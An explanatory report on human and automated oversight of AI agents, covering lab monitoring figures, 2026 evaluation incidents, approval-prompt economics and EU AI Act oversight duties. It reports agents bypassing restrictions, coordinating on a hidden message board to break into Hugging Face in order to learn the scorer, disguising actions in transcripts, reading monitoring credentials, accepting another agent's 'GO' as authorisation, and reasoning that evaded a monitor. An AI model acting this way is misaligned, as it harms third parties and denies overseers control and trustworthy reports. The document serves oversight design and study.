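Anthropic uses software to select which of its agents' work people review. Every week, its monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned. Further automated review narrows these to about 50 cases for people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic and its competitors use agents to develop their next models, so they supervise very large numbers of capable agents. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers, in one case more than six months before the discovery.

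### What people still do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress:

| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's work in August |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | AI has no role, or a smaller one than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
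| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, develops and tests a solution and deploys it without people | None |

The share at AL4 had been under 1% in February. But AL4 includes human supervision by definition, so the index doesn't measure the quality of that supervision. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own models, which used Slack messages and other internal records. A message such as "Claude built the new data pipeline" may not show how often an engineer had to correct the work.

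OpenAI describes a similar division of work. By its own measurements, it has built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write.

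People also step in while agents work. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an agent to classify the sessions, and the figure doesn't distinguish correcting a file name from stopping a dangerous action, so it is better evidence that agents need help than that people keep them safe.

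By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who only watched agents would have had to follow about three at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June.

### Monitoring by software

Both companies rely on monitors, programs that check what agents do and can block an action or raise an alert. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. One monitor screens every action before it runs, much as auto mode does for customers. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day.

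A second monitor examines transcripts afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people, or one for every 4.5 million decisions. Whether 50 is enough depends on how many serious cases there are, which cannot be determined from Anthropic's counts. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends a more informative measure, in which companies put made-up transcripts of attacks through their monitoring and report how many reach a person, how many that person escalates, and how long detection takes.

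Monitoring also uses computing power that could go to research. In a sample week in July, safety work of all kinds took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for work that AI did itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

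OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after trouble with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but it got around its restrictions and opened a pull request on GitHub because the benchmark's public instructions said to submit results there. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

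OpenAI paused internal use of the model and then added a monitor, described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Like Kaptein and colleagues' path policies, the monitor evaluates everything the agent has done so far rather than one action at a time. If the agent seems to be bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can examine the record and let the agent continue if it was a false alarm. The user is on the loop until the monitor pauses the session, after which she is in the loop.

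OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier failures. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the agent was allowed to end on its machine. It did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access. In September, OpenAI warned that more capable systems "can become harder to monitor".

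In February and March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but couldn't have made it highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

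### The incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. When OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched its own records and found incidents it had not known about.

| Incident | When agents acted | When the company found out | When it disclosed the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems | January | August | September |
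| Three other Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |

Detection took about ten days for the Hugging Face incident, at least twelve weeks for the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic discovered in July, and more than six months for the January incident. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later assessment by Anthropic.

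The table is probably incomplete. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident while it was testing Claude Mythos 5. Researchers say that OpenAI's agents used at least ten sites that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

All the incidents in the table happened during cybersecurity evaluations. The companies had left out many of their usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. That approach is safe only if the models can't reach real systems.

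### What the agents at OpenAI did

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

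The agents were trying to pass a test of whether they could exploit flaws in software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Many agents had an answer that would have been accepted, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In response, OpenAI is training its models to report a broken or impossible task, ask for clarification or stop.

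Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Another paused because it recognised that it had no authority to act on Hugging Face's systems. It resumed after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Waiting for approval failed as a safeguard because the agent accepted that approval from another agent.

The agents also interfered with their own supervision. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were partly false because agents had disguised their actions, though only on a small scale. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents later read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A governance plane is meant to keep its records and credentials out of an agent's reach.

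### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack, and one more before its own investigation began:

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation needn't stop |
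| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared service, which failed | Security staff repaired and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its agents until 20 July |
| 19 July | Another alert reported unusual activity | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the runs |

The first of these signs came about six weeks before the attack. People noticed parts of the problem, but nobody who could stop the runs connected them in time. The rebuild in early July wiped the message board as a side effect, and by 8 July the agents had made another.

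The attack had also subsided before OpenAI intervened. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but couldn't establish why so many ended then. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the compromised credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

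OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight. An alert also might not have been enough, since the one in June hadn't stopped the evaluation. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations.

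In Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. These incidents stayed hidden longer because nobody was monitoring the evaluations as they ran. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in July and found three incidents within two days, but it missed the January incident. It discovered that one only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. It then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

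The runs involved lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so someone who checked every eight hours would have seen all of them in progress, but might not have seen them soon enough to prevent the harm. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security software removed it.

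### When an agent's reasoning misleads its readers

In its July report, Anthropic accepted the models' stated reasoning as evidence of what they believed. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs.

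To test the explanation for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't change its behaviour much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that it came from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

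This kind of reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation, but it caught the others. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier, which would have blocked two of the three incidents tested. The results support this practice, though it didn't prevent every miss.

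Newer models behave better, but not well enough to make monitoring unnecessary. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about using this result to predict behavior outside the simulation, because the models correctly said it wasn't real.

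### How much agents can do before someone stops them

A simple calculation shows why delay matters more as agents become faster and more numerous:

exposure = number of agents × actions per agent per minute × minutes until someone stops them

If 1,000 agents each take two actions a minute and people stop them after 30 minutes, the agents will have taken 1,000 × 2 × 30 = 60,000 actions. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any of the incidents, but the rate is plausible. Anthropic's August figures imply an average of about 0.75 decisions per agent per minute, if its counts of agents and decisions cover the same platform.

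Thirty minutes is also realistic for a well-organised response. Under OpenAI's new rules, people who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The 30 minutes start when they get the alert, so if the monitor took ten minutes to raise it, the exposure would be 80,000 actions.

Exposure measures only the opportunity for harm. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, 60,000 actions would include about six harmful ones. The formula also assumes a constant number of agents, but at OpenAI more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July. When the number of agents is growing like this, each extra minute of delay adds more exposure than the one before.

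Suppose every action is a request to another organisation's computer. The table compares a faster human response with a limit on how many such requests each of the 1,000 agents can make before it needs fresh permission:

| Arrangement | Requests at 2 per minute | Requests at 20 per minute |
|---|---|---|
| People stop the agents after 30 minutes | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| People stop the agents after 3 minutes | 6,000 | 60,000 |
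| Each agent can make 10 requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |

People who respond within three minutes do better than the limit at the slower speed, but at the faster speed they would have to respond within 30 seconds just to match it. People can only understand an alert so quickly, while the limit stays the same however fast the agents work. A ban on outside requests would reduce the number to zero at either speed, but it would also block requests that agents have a good reason to make.

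These figures hold only if the limit works. OpenAI's agents got around its limits. Anthropic believed it had cut off internet access but hadn't checked carefully enough. It now requires outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use hardened sandboxes with no internet access by default. They must also verify the isolation before every evaluation, state what is off limits and monitor the models continuously, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. If the limit still fails, how much the agents can do again depends on how quickly someone notices.

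### What the pauses show about the power to stop

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, before it had confirmed any break-in. It had found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. OpenAI's on-call staff, by contrast, had let an evaluation continue on 27 June. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an alert that nobody can explain should now lead to a pause by default.

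Larger pauses followed. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training sandboxes. It later paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also locked away the internal research model that had driven most of the attack. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays, so it could evidently stop work that it valued.

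Pausing one model doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of work. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened restrictions on Astra, its upcoming model, because of early evidence that it might have dangerous cyber capabilities. The following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

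Moving the computing power may still have reduced the risk if the other models were less dangerous or had better safeguards. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the Hugging Face incident, so restricting the newest model wouldn't remove every risk of that kind.

The pauses all depended on the company knowing that something was wrong. Legal duties to report incidents, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, also begin only once a company knows about them. As The Next Web points out, finding out can be expensive, and Anthropic needed a search that few other developers could afford. A company that searches less may therefore find and report fewer incidents.

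Outside investigators could make it harder for companies to overlook problems, but so far they depend on the companies' cooperation. Any company in METR's assessment of the four laboratories could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims, partly to preserve its working relationships. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over an initial eight weeks.

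Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to its employees'. That could help the evaluators discover an incident sooner, but they will have to persuade Anthropic to stop a run unless it also gives them the power to do so.

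## Which decisions should still wait for a person?

The power to stop a run helps only if the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to use it. To prevent faster harm, such as the loss of the shop's orders, a person has to decide before the action runs. Four properties make an action a good candidate for waiting:

| Property | Should probably wait | Can probably go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to reverse | Deleting orders that have no backup | Editing a file under version control |
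| Large possible harm | Changing the price of every product | Rewording an internal log message |
| Reach beyond the agent's workspace | Emailing customers | Running tests in a sandbox |
| Novelty | The first refund an agent issues | The two-hundredth routine update of a test file |

It also matters whether the reviewer can judge the action from what she sees. If the approval prompt for a dangerous action shows only a script's name, asking her adds a delay but very little safety. The action then needs a more informative prompt, a better-informed reviewer or a ban.

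Some of these properties change with time. The shop can easily reverse a wrong price within the hour, but not after it has shipped 300 orders at that price.

### Why people stop agents at plans, merges, releases and policy changes

An agent's plan should wait for a person because rejecting it before most of the work is done wastes little effort. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them. Merges and releases should also wait, because colleagues start to build on a change once it is merged and a release affects customers. So should policy changes, which alter many later decisions and may remove the other approval steps. All four decisions are rare compared with tool calls, and each gives the reviewer something to read.

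Many developers like this arrangement. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way over confirming everything at the end. These preferences don't show that people catch more mistakes at milestones.

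The shop lost its orders after the plan was approved but before the merge. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) cites research showing that people trust plausible plans too readily, and argues for putting the checkpoint on the irreversible step. A team therefore needs to require a person's approval before any irreversible command, in addition to reviewing the plan and the merge.

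### When is it worth asking?

A simple rule compares what a person is likely to prevent with the cost of interrupting her. Ask if:

p × L × c > k

Here p is the probability that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, c is the probability that the person catches it, and k is the loss caused by the interruption.

Anthropic's test gives one value for c. People refused 5.2% of the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. With that value, p has to be the chance that an action is harmful even though the check allowed it. The probabilities and losses below are invented, and the last two catch rates show what better reviewing would be worth:

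| | Smaller risk | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Expected loss without asking | $10 | $10,000 |
| Saved by asking, at a 5.2% catch rate | $0.52 | $520 |
| At 20% | $2 | $2,000 |
| At 60% | $6 | $6,000 |

If a developer's time costs $100 an hour and a prompt takes just over a minute, each interruption costs about $2. Asking about the smaller risk then loses money at a 5.2% catch rate, but asking about the larger one is clearly worthwhile.

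Prompts also cause approval fatigue, which in Anthropic's test cut people's refusal rate from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose 50 prompts about the smaller risk come before one about the larger risk and cause the same drop. The value of asking about the larger risk then falls from $1,700 to $500. Spread over the 50 earlier prompts, that $1,200 loss is $24 per prompt, while each of those prompts saves 52 cents.

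Removing routine prompts might therefore raise the catch rate for those that remain. Better wording might help too, since a developer is more likely to refuse "this will delete 48,000 orders from the live database" than a raw test command. The 60% in the table comes from Yan's experiment, where people answered 18 plain-language prompts. That figure is probably too high for this case, because commands that get past an automated check also seem to be harder for people to catch.

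A slower review can be worth its higher cost. Ten minutes of the developer's time costs about $17. If that raised her catch rate to 60%, the review would still cost more than it saved on the smaller risk, but on the larger one it would save about $5,500 more than a quick prompt. The rule also leaves out the cost of harmless actions that she refuses by mistake, which a team should add to k.

### Where the rule fails

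The rule depends on a probability that people rarely know. If an interruption costs $2 and the catch rate is 5.2%, asking a person about an action that could lose $10 million is worth the cost when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 260,000. Nobody can tell by intuition whether an agent's action is above or below that threshold.

A clean record can justify dropping an approval prompt when the possible loss is small, but hardly ever when it is very large. If a type of action has caused no harm in n independent attempts, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in 260,000, a team would need about 780,000 clean runs, all in similar circumstances. A new type of action has no record, which is a reason to ask a person first.

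The rule also fails for catastrophic losses because it compares asking only with not asking, when it is often better to forbid the action or make it reversible. Asking about the larger risk reduces the expected loss from $10,000 to $9,480, so the prompt is worth its cost but leaves almost all of the expected loss. A $50 backup that limited the damage to $10,000 would reduce the expected loss to $10.

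Averages can also mislead. A shop bankrupted by a $10 million loss can't make it up over the next thousand decisions. If the agent publishes customers' addresses, much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk, and the shop may not count their losses.

### Approval in published agent loops

Macedo's study gives some idea of where developers put approvals in practice. Macedo read and hand-classified 50 entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue of reusable instructions for running an agent repeatedly. Each entry specifies what starts the loop, its goal, how to check the work and when to stop.

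Designers of these loops mostly use people to authorise actions and software to check the quality of the work. Human approval appears in 36% of the loops, mostly before actions that are destructive, financial, external or in production, which matches the properties in the first table fairly closely. The main check on quality is a test or fixed rule in 70% of the loops, another model's judgement in 22%, and a person in only one loop.

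A person also starts 78% of the loops by hand, so they are less independent than talk of unattended agents suggests. But the catalogue isn't a random sample, and another reader might have classified some entries differently. The entries also describe how designers meant the loops to work, so they don't show whether anyone reads the approval requests carefully.

### Sorting code by risk

In regulated industries, a team may have to prove that a person approved certain changes. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes sorting coding tasks by four criteria: whether the code affects a function that a regulator requires people to oversee, how close the code is to customers, whether the team can reverse it, and how sensitive the data is.

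| Kind of code | What waits for a person |
|---|---|
| Functions that a regulator wants people to oversee, such as credit approval | The agent's approach before it writes the code, and later the deployment |
| Code that customers use directly, or supporting code that involves personal data or irreversible changes | The deployment |
| Other internal code | Nothing, though software monitors the result |

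An agent may never approve the deployment of code it wrote. If the software cannot classify a task confidently, Kang wants it to apply the strictest treatment.

The published procedure doesn't always do that. It checks whether customers use the code directly before it checks for uncertainty, so a banking-app change that can't be classified confidently would need approval only at deployment. It checks reversibility and personal data only for code that supports customer-facing systems indirectly. Kang's examples of work that needs no approval include a new pipeline for a test environment, but an outdated test configuration destroyed the shop's orders, so internal work can also do harm.

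Kang estimates that this scheme would preserve about 91% of the speed of agents working without such controls. The figure is a weighted average of assumptions:

0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% = 91.1%

The weights are the shares of internal, customer-related and regulated work, and the percentages are the speeds Kang assumes for each. Other assumptions give results from 84% to 97%. There is no data from a company that uses the scheme.

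A type of task can move to lighter oversight after at least 20 clean deployments in a row, if reviewers reject fewer than 5% and the compliance staff agree. Twenty deployments are too few to reveal faults reliably. If one deployment in 20 were faulty, there would still be a 36% chance of 20 clean ones, and if one in 1,000 were disastrous, there would be a 98% chance of seeing no disasters. A low rejection rate may also mean that reviewers are approving work without reading it. Kang would check for this by tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change anything.

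### Learning when to ask

Kang's scheme applies the same rules to everyone. Hedwig, the prototype coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built, instead learns when each developer wants it to ask.

Hedwig first enforces fixed rules, such as a ban on changing the live configuration, in software outside the language model. A small statistical model then scores each remaining action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, the developer's earlier approvals and refusals, and the agent's stated confidence. In the demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead silently. An action that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 also goes ahead but appears in a summary for the developer to inspect afterwards, and one that scores below 0.20 waits for the developer's approval.

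Each of her decisions adjusts the model for that project. Repeatedly approving changes to a file makes later prompts about it less likely, and refusing them makes prompts more likely. She can also withdraw her trust in one area, such as the interface that other programs use, without resetting everything else.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They trained it on the simulated decisions of a cautious developer and a permissive one, and gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same preferences. Another model judged which operations should have waited for a person.

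| Simulated developer | Operations that should have waited | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6 times and caught all 4 | Asked twice and caught 2 |
| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Never asked |

Hedwig was safer for the cautious developer but more annoying for the permissive one. The comparison is only illustrative because it used a single run with no real developers and excluded Claude Code's built-in permission prompts.

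Hedwig's design has some worrying features. It doesn't yet consider whether an action is reversible. Shukla and colleagues simulated three developer profiles to show how the model adapts, and in all three the agent's own confidence came to count more towards automatic approval, so an overconfident agent would face fewer checks. The weight on risky types of change moved towards approval for the cautious developer and away from it for the permissive one, which is the opposite of what each would want, unless the direction is mislabelled in the paper.

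Learning from approvals also assumes that people mean them. A tired developer who keeps clicking "allow" could teach Hedwig to ask less often, whether or not the actions were safe. Hedwig records how carefully the developer reviews, which could reduce the problem, but only a trial with real developers would show by how much.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

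- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system in a safe state

Most of this describes a person on the loop. Article 14 requires a person to be in the loop only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

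The article probably doesn't cover the shop's coding agent. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or because it is used in one of eight areas. INNOQ's *Annex III* lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software development isn't one of them. A credit-scoring program that an agent helped write could be high-risk, but that doesn't automatically make the agent high-risk. An agent would be more likely to qualify if it served as a safety component, like the AI-controlled fire alarm in a cloud computing centre that the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives as an example.

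The requirements for the eight areas were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It took effect six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

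It is unclear how regulators would judge whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and a trained overseer. An experiment could plant dangerous actions and count how many the overseer stops, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how many would be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make overseers aware of their bias is also hard to enforce. It adds that this duty falls too heavily on providers, since the deployer's working conditions can also cause the bias.

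### Requiring oversight that people can't provide

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks requirements of this kind can do harm. His survey of 41 policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), found that people can't do the oversight the policies ask of them. It also found that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because a human reviewer makes a system look safer than it is. When the system fails, blame shifts from the officials who adopted it and the company that sold it to the staff who used it, which Green illustrates with a wrongful arrest in Detroit.

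He proposes putting the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

Green wrote about government decisions, where an official may have no quick way to tell whether an algorithm is right. A software team has tests, backups and test copies, so its reviewers may have an easier job. But his demand for evidence applies to software too, so the shop couldn't count its permission prompts as a safeguard until it had measured how often its developers refuse dangerous commands planted as a test.

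Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analysed several high-profile accidents with automated systems, along with their press coverage. She found that people may hold someone in that position responsible even when that person had little control over what the system did. She compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

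Approval prompts could easily create such a zone. After dozens of harmless requests, a developer sees one line of code and clicks "allow", and the log records her name. Kang's scheme goes further by requiring the approver's identity and a signed authorisation wherever a person must approve a deployment. For the most heavily regulated code, it also records the time of the review. Those records help an auditor establish that somebody approved the change, but they don't show whether that person had a realistic chance of noticing what was wrong with it.

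### Who answers for an action that the policy allowed?

Suppose the usual test command ran on the live database without anyone clicking to approve it. An engineer at the shop had written a rule that always allows that command. A developer asked the agent to fix the discount, and the vendor's software applied the rule, skipped its automated check and ran the command. The engineer, the developer and the vendor can each blame one of the others.

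The engineer had the most control over this kind of command, and could have allowed it only with a password for the test copy. But the rule may have been sound when she wrote it, before the configuration file went out of date. If a different team was responsible for that file, that team shares the blame.

The developer chose to use the agent, but she asked for an ordinary bug fix and never saw the database address. Holding her responsible because she started the task would make her the crumple zone. The case against her would be stronger if she had ignored a warning or told the agent to use the live database.

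The vendor chose to let customers' rules override its check. That choice is defensible if the vendor explains the consequences clearly, but less so if it advertises the check as protection against this kind of accident. If the command had reached the check and passed, the vendor would bear much more of the responsibility.

It is reasonable to hold people responsible for what they had the power and the information to prevent. The shop is still responsible to its customers, who can't be expected to investigate its permission settings. Kang likewise argues that banks remain responsible for the code they run, whether a person or an agent wrote it. How the shop and the vendor divide the cost depends on their contract and the law that applies to it.

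The shop can make the question easier to answer before anything goes wrong. It could give every "always allow" rule a named owner and an expiry date, so somebody has to reconsider it. When a person approves an action, the log could include what the prompt showed her, how long she looked at it and how many other prompts she had answered that day. An investigator could then tell a careless approval from one that almost anybody would have given.
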